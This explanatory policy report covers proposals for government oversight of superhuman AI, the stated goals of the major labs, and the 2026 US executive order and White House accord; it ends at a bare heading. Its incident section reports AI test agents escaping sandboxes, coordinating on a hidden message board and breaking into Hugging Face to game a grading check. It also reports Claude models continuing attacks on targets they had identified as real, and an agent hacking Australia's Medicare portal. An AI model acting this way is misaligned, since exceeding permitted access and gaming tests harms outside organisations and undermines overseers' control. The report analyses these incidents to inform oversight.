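# Government oversight of attempts to build smarter-than-human AI: the proposals, the labs' stated goals and public support

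## What smarter-than-human AI means and where a government can step in

Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. Governments now have to decide how to respond, and the proposals differ widely. In September 2026, six American technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban the technology permanently. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) covers both and reports that Congress has no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

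### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. The two differ in degree, and there is no agreed test for when an AI has passed from one to the other. Companies and legislators each write their own definitions.

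A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A company that stops improving its models loses the label as its rivals release better ones.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces the next, more capable systems. At the low end, engineers use a model to write code faster. At the high end, a model would design, train and check its successor without supervision. Governments care about this mainly because, if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, AI could go from matching people to exceeding them in less time than a legislature needs to pass a law.

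"Human level" is hard to use as a measure because AI ability is very uneven. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new line of research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to do one such vague task, designing new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said outperformed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation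 of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A system can therefore be superhuman at breaking into computers but poor at judging what is worth doing, and AI may become dangerous in one field well before AGI exists.

### Capability in autumn 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. On METR's original chart, that length doubled about every four months. An update of 20 November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR also spent from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic with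 access to internal data. It found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, but called that share very uncertain.

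Neither figure measures the distance to superintelligence. A horizon of several hours does not mean that a model can take over several hours of a person's job, because the test tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to mark. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research work than on the benchmark, and that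 the gap is widening.

The public cannot check the Anthropic estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also concedes that its index could overstate the gain, because it too relies on tasks that are easy to verify. But the index could understate future gains if automation spreads to more of the research.

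### The incidents of summer 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents (software that carries out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) broke into outside organisations while being tested. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* traces several of the bills now before Congress to the largest of these break-ins, and advocates of almost every position cite at least one of the break-ins.

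The largest began inside OpenAI. In May and June the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept most of them from reaching the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents, left on an internal software server, to 12 May, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

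The test was a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those exercises looked for answers elsewhere. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, through exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR (2026), which investigated the case with the safety group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

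Much of the attack did not even help the agents pass the test. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read a public description of the grading that did not match the version OpenAI used, and some went on attacking for days to satisfy a check that did not exist. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It also shows how uneven the agents' abilities were, since they used great technical skill to act on a wrong guess.

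Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six that had ended in real break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a contractor, which left the test machines online even though Anthropic's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The model, Claude, got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. One version, Opus 4.7, carried on in all four of its runs after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Another, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped once the evidence showed that its target was real.

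Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in what the model is disposed to do. This is the company's assessment of its own case, and it was in talks with METR about an outside review. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The Australian case did little damage but caused a diplomatic row. On 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. It hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports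 that the portal held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no sign the agent had opened patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but gave notice on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to documents tabled in parliament and cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

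All of these break-ins happened while a company or its contractor was testing a model. No customer was involved, and a law that covers only products on sale would not have applied to any of them.

### One model, from chips to customers

To build a frontier model, a developer buys or rents very large numbers of specialised chips and runs them in data centres. A government can count and restrict these chips because they are physical objects, few firms design the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. Congress already treats chips as a security matter. In December 2026, senators questioned the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading chip designer, amid worries that powerful chips could reach China. But a government can't tell from an order for chips how the finished model will behave.

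The next step is the training run. The chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first on a mass of data and then through reinforcement learning. Developers can estimate the amount of arithmetic in advance, so some laws are triggered by a compute threshold, a set number of operations such as 10^25 or 10^26. Problems can also emerge during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the computer systems around the model became more frequent during a training run that fed into the Hugging Face model, and that training then reinforced the behavior.

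Once a model works, the company uses it internally. Staff test it, write code with it and apply it to research on its successor. Outsiders see less of this stage, called internal deployment, than of any other. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the acceleration shows up only when those models are counted. Figures for Anthropic partly support this. The company's published document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR's figure on Anthropic's own index, which included unreleased models, was 1.9. Recursive self-improvement would also take place during internal deployment. A model may never be released at all, as OpenAI had planned for the one that drove the Hugging Face attack.

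A company usually releases a model to the public either by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. For years after release, customers build the model into products and use it to run agents. During that time, authorities can require incident reports, hold someone liable or order a shutdown, though a shutdown order does little about copies the developer no longer controls.

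In practice the stages overlap. Companies test models while training continues, and a model in internal use helps to train the next one.

### The instruments and the stages they reach

| Instrument | What it requires | Where it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer reports its safety plans, test results and incidents | Mainly release and use; earlier stages if the duty names them |
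| Outside audit | A body the developer does not control checks its safety practices | Training, internal deployment, release and use, given access to records |
| Government testing | Public experts probe a model for dangerous abilities | From the first working version; usually shortly before release |
| Approval regime | No release, or no use at all, until an authority permits it | Release; internal deployment under the stricter form |
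| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities grow | Chips, training and internal deployment |
| Ban | No development or deployment of superintelligence | Training above all, with controls on chips to enforce it |
| Public ownership | The state owns or controls the developer or its data centres | Every stage that the owned assets cover |

Disclosure, audits and tests produce information that somebody else has to act on. How much they produce depends on the terms of access. METR's work at Anthropic covered training data and unreleased models, about as much access as any outside check has had, but the company still decided what the public could read. In the United States, an executive order asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists notes that developers may decline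 to take part and, because the benchmarks are classified, cannot see what the government is testing for.

Testing is also risky, because finding out whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try. The Hugging Face attack resulted from such a test. An approval rule that applied at release would have come too late to prevent it, but a rule on internal use might have forced OpenAI to secure its sandboxes first.

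Some lawmakers also want the government to be able to suspend a company's work or make it keep a "kill switch". Either measure would work only if someone noticed the danger in time. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, eight days after its agents had entered Hugging Face.

Pacing and a ban both have to cover the stages before release, because a limit on released products would leave a company free to build whatever it liked in-house. Pacing limits the speed of development but leaves open whether smarter-than-human AI is eventually built, while a ban prohibits building it, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Public ownership puts the government in control of development but doesn't determine how fast or safe that development will be. A government that feared a rival state might push its own laboratory harder than shareholders would.

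A government can combine several of these, as Australia plans to do following the Medicare breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes a regulator that would oversee security controls during development and deployment, run its own evaluations of models and impose penalties. Companies would also have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. Both acknowledged that, for now, they decide whether to tell anyone about them.

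## What the leading labs say they are trying to build

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the developers' own descriptions are the main evidence of what it might be. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all use the word but mean different things by it, and OpenAI has revised its aims several times.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's original goal was AGI, which its 2018 charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must do better than people, but only at work that somebody would pay for. Time gives the example of a system that could manage a complex coding project from start to finish. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* used a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", which is hard to distinguish from superintelligence.

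In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would judge which projects qualify. OpenAI worried that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends non-profit control of the company, quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, making a similar point, that the goal was for AGI to go well, whoever built it.

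In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", which he didn't define. He said the purpose was to speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people can manage alone and so create abundance. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. It proposed that developers first solve alignment, meaning they could guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman also wrote that "we are about to find out" how far AI can go beyond human intelligence.

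In 2026 OpenAI's leaders wrote more about who would control the technology. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) said he preferred a future in which people hold superintelligence in a decentralised way to one in which a few companies control it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the change from the charter as less about AGI and more about power. Altman left out the charter's promise to stop competing, but he expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise.

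OpenAI set its most demanding standard that same April, in a policy publication about AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in an article reposted by europe.pub. This standard rises as AI assistants improve, because better assistants make the people in the comparison more capable. A system meets it only when people working with AI can no longer add enough to keep up with it.

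*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published in June 2026, listed three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Only the first had a date. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research in tandem with its staff, but they did not say how large a fraction. This is softer than the common account of OpenAI's plans, which gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. They also rejected automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous.

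### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

OpenAI then attached a much stronger condition to the project. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, makes two proposals for standards that all developers would share.

One proposal is to limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Alignment alone would therefore not be enough, which is a change from June 2025, when Altman's plan went straight from solving alignment to making superintelligence cheap.

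The other proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would mainly assess monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing. Developers currently rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman has said this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

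The two men also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. Altman called the limit a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He admitted it was not a natural position for him.

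Altman and Brockman have not given a figure for how far AI may exceed people, which they consider a question for society, or named a body that would decide whether a developer's safeguards suffice. They want to base the thresholds on perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued a week before the statement that perplexity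 tracks the general process that produces a model's particular skills, and he published OpenAI's internal figures as a first step.

That makes perplexity a reasonable way to compare models on the same text. It is less suited to the limit Altman and Brockman have in mind, because predicting text is not what people mean by intelligence. A perplexity score also doesn't show how far a model surpasses people, so someone would still have to work out which scores correspond to which advantages.

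### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the company's AI projects under a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June 2025. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight", he told staff in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. A month later, in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he described the aim as giving each person a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them pursue their own goals, largely through devices such as glasses. He contrasted this with the aim of unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on a dole. The letter does not define superintelligence or set a deadline, though he thought the rest of the decade would probably decide which path the technology took. He set a modest safety condition, that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks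 and careful about which models it released openly.

Zuckerberg added a rough date to this aim in *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto that *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) reported on 10 August 2026. He wrote that people would use superintelligence "beyond human capacity" in the next few years. He expected it to contribute mainly through invention rather than automation, and he predicted more employment over time. He also made wide distribution part of the safety plan, arguing that a balance of power is safer than trusting a few institutions to be benevolent. This argument addresses the fear that one company or state will dominate everyone else. It does much less to address the fear that nobody will control the systems, because distributing a system that its developer can't control would only create more copies of it.

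At Meta's annual Connect event in September, Zuckerberg said that personal superintelligence was "now within reach" and that he expected Muse, the company's AI agent, to become the one that billions of people use. According to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026), Muse could at the time browse the web, fill out forms, manage email, book travel and compare prices. In October Meta followed with Muse Wonder, a closed model whose best versions it will sell directly to businesses, according to Búsqueda's *Zuckerberg afirma que Meta ya alcanzó "frontera" de IA*. Meta can still offer the free versions that Zuckerberg had promised to billions of people, but they will not be the most capable ones.

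### Microsoft

Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, after renegotiating its deal with OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, leads the team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the team as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to AGI.

Suleyman draws a clearer line between AGI and superintelligence than OpenAI does. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that people often understand AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond that. The team's page, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI designed to stay controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity.

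In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) also called for "domain-specific superintelligence" with practical benefits for billions of people, rather than a system that can endlessly improve itself and escape control in pursuit of whatever purpose it arrives at. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft is prepared to give up some capability for this. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". Microsoft's position had not visibly changed by September 2026, when chief executive Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment.

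### Other developers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that could work alone on a task for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Google DeepMind uses the term AGI. In an April 2025 paper on safety, its researchers considered a very capable form of AGI plausible by 2030.

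Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its founders said that superintelligence would be their only product, and that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe, which describes a use for very capable AI more than a level of ability.

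In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

| Developer | Term | Meaning given | Date offered | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI; superintelligence | AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work; a later text speaks of beating the smartest people even with AI's help | March 2028, for AI doing a significant fraction of its research | Benefit all of humanity |
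| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Beyond human capacity and directed by its user | "The next few years" (2026) | Invention and personal goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Far beyond human performance, in particular fields, under human control | – | Practical benefits for billions |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly 2026 (said in 2024) | Faster progress, above all in biology and health |
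| Google DeepMind | AGI | In its "exceptional" form, level with the top 1% of skilled adults at many non-physical tasks | Plausibly by 2030 | Benefit humanity |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | – | – | Build it safely, as the only product |
| xAI | AGI | – | – | Understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | AGI | – | – | Answer basic research questions |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | Improves itself and surpasses people | – | Solve large scientific and engineering problems |

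### Where the aims differ

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company that wants to build AI that exceeds people in chosen fields, while OpenAI and Meta want general systems. Suleyman's restriction to chosen fields would rule out a single machine better than people at everything, and it should make a system easier to test, because the testers know what it is for. How much safer this makes the system depends on the field, since a model that is superhuman only at AI research could build the general system its makers had decided against.

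None of the three companies says it wants AI to act on its own behalf. OpenAI's automated researcher is meant to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", and Meta's agent is meant to work for its user around the clock. But human direction can mean approving each step or setting a goal once and reading the result. An agent that works while its owner sleeps must run for hours without anyone approving its steps, much like the test agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. Altman has set an outer limit on this autonomy, writing in November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

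The companies disagree most about whether to build superintelligence if they can't make it safe. OpenAI now says that it shouldn't be built in that case, and Microsoft says that it will accept less capability. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the Financial Times, in an interview that Búsqueda published in Spanish, that people can engineer AI responsibly with normal safety measures and that each lab should answer for the safety of its own models. He also believes that Meta has to be at the frontier to achieve its vision.

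OpenAI's refusal is conditional, and the condition is hard to test. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman wrote in September that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping". The company did pause training of its most capable models that month, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the goal, and OpenAI has not described the evidence that would persuade it to give up the goal.

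### What the labs claim about automating their own research

Almost all of the companies' claims about AI doing AI research are self-reported, and many are published without an explanation of the method behind them. In June 2025 Altman wrote that scientists were telling OpenAI they had become two or three times more productive. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without people. Seven weeks later Zuckerberg claimed, without publishing a figure, that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably.

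A year later, Altman and Pachocki predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". They wanted this partly to help with alignment, which they regard as a hard research problem. They think their researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes. The argument is partly circular, because OpenAI would be relying on AI systems to help establish whether it can trust AI systems. It may still be correct if people can check the results more easily than they could have produced them.

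Anthropic's claim has come closest to an outside check. METR used the company's own data and estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with Anthropic's 1.7. Both figures describe how fast the models improve, not how much research AI does compared with people. A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more staff.

### Are the statements marketing, or too vague to mean anything?

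Meta's use of "superintelligence" for an agent that books travel supports the sceptical view that companies use the word to attract investors, customers and recruits, but the company's spending is harder to explain that way. In June 2025 Meta made a $14.8 billion investment that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its superintelligence unit, according to PPC Land. It offered researchers at OpenAI, Google and Apple pay packages of several hundred million dollars, and reportedly a billion in one case, according to VentureBeat. Zuckerberg said in an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that he decided to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion" before he had seen the models the money was for.

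Meta's spending is too large to be explained as publicity, and it shows that the company expected much more capable models and wanted to own them. It doesn't show that Meta expected superintelligence, since a company that only wanted to sell the best assistant or catch up with OpenAI might have spent as much. The evidence that OpenAI is serious about its goal comes more from what it has disclosed. Pachocki conceded that publishing the perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, which would be an odd thing to do for publicity alone.

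The charge of vagueness is stronger. Fortune (2025) called superintelligence a vague term when Zuckerberg adopted it, and OpenAI's definitions have shifted. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects more fundamentally that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, is simply what the tests test, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected some 70 expert definitions, no two of which quite agreed. If Brock is right, "smarter than people" is not a point on a scale that a company could reach or a government could forbid.

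OpenAI proposes perplexity as a way to measure intelligence, and the idea has some support outside the company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi considers it a good candidate for one measure of intelligence and thanks OpenAI for publishing despite a real downside for the company. Brock could reply that perplexity is just another thing to test, which Pachocki has chosen to call intelligence.

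A company doesn't need to settle this dispute to act. OpenAI's staff could roughly determine, without defining intelligence, whether AI systems are doing a significant fraction of the company's research in March 2028. An AI that did most of that work would matter to governments whatever it was called. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the safety promises. OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people can't be applied until somebody chooses a measure and a number.

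### Outside grades of the labs' plans

The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A panel of outside experts grades the companies on several subjects, including existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. No company scored higher than a D on existential safety in either of the index's 2025 editions, although Anthropic received a C+ overall. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and it chose both the panel and the questions. The grades also predate OpenAI's statement of November 2026, which adds a principle that the earlier plans lacked but does not yet include a method for applying it.

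## The case for leaving oversight to the companies under a voluntary accord

The Trump administration wants the companies that build frontier AI to police themselves, with outside auditors but without a new federal law. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But people who take the risks seriously can also support self-policing if they expect companies to manage those risks better than Congress would.

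### Why supporters prefer self-policing

Frontier AI changes faster than legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) welcomes a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act but considers time the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A rule based on today's tests could be out of date before it took effect, whereas companies can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting.

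Developers also know their own systems better than officials do, because they design the training, keep the records and see the faults first. But Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. In the summer break-ins, OpenAI's staff misread an alarm and Anthropic misunderstood its contractor. Developers' knowledge is a good reason for inspectors to work closely with them, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone.

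Supporters expect AI to bring very large benefits, which delay would postpone. Trump has called it bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. David Sacks, who used to coordinate Trump's AI policy and still advises him on it, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (quoted in Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). Both men also worry about losing the lead to China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces that priority through the administration's AI plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and its proposals to Congress in March 2026.

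Companies that police themselves would still be subject to existing law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He has also warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

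A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers gives some reason to be suspicious of company-written rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release, and that it reads like a victory for the company's business interests. The bill also counts against self-policing, since a company that would shape a law to suit itself could do the same with a voluntary standard.

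Many people in the industry have a financial reason to agree with Trump. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, founders and investors said that Trump's hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI-powered defence and security systems, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

### The executive order of June 2026

On his first day back in office, Trump repealed an order by President Biden requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Part of that idea returned in voluntary form because of the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws. Some officials had even spoken of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines.

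The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied overnight against the draft executive order. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies had asked for 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

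The order's text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
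- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer fewer and still follow the order. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, which leaves out models whose main danger lies in biology. And because the access period precedes a release, it doesn't cover models that a developer plans to keep in-house, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

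Participating companies also have to accept a good deal of uncertainty. The government must share its assessments only "as appropriate", and the order sets no deadline for a response. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, concludes that developers can do little to challenge a designation. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

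Officials finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government still had not published it in mid-October.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. AP lists Altman as OpenAI's signatory, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names Greg Brockman. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and an executive order issued the same day requires federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows. The accord therefore applies to current models and sets no special conditions for systems smarter than people.

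The accord is 308 words long. Each signatory agrees to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits companies to ensuring that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
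- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers more of the development process than the June order because it applies to training as well as release. It would have applied to the tests that led to the summer's break-ins. It also treats hacking by an AI agent as a fault that the developer must prevent, whether or not anyone intended it.

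The accord is weakest on enforcement. It has no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord doesn't provide for sharing their findings with the government or the public. The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Two companies could therefore pass audits based on very different tests. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

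Supporters can answer that the accord is a beginning. It says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant step because the leaders of every major American lab had made the same commitment. That reduces one disadvantage of caution, since a company that pays for audits knows its main American rivals have promised to do the same.

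### The Super Intelligence Force

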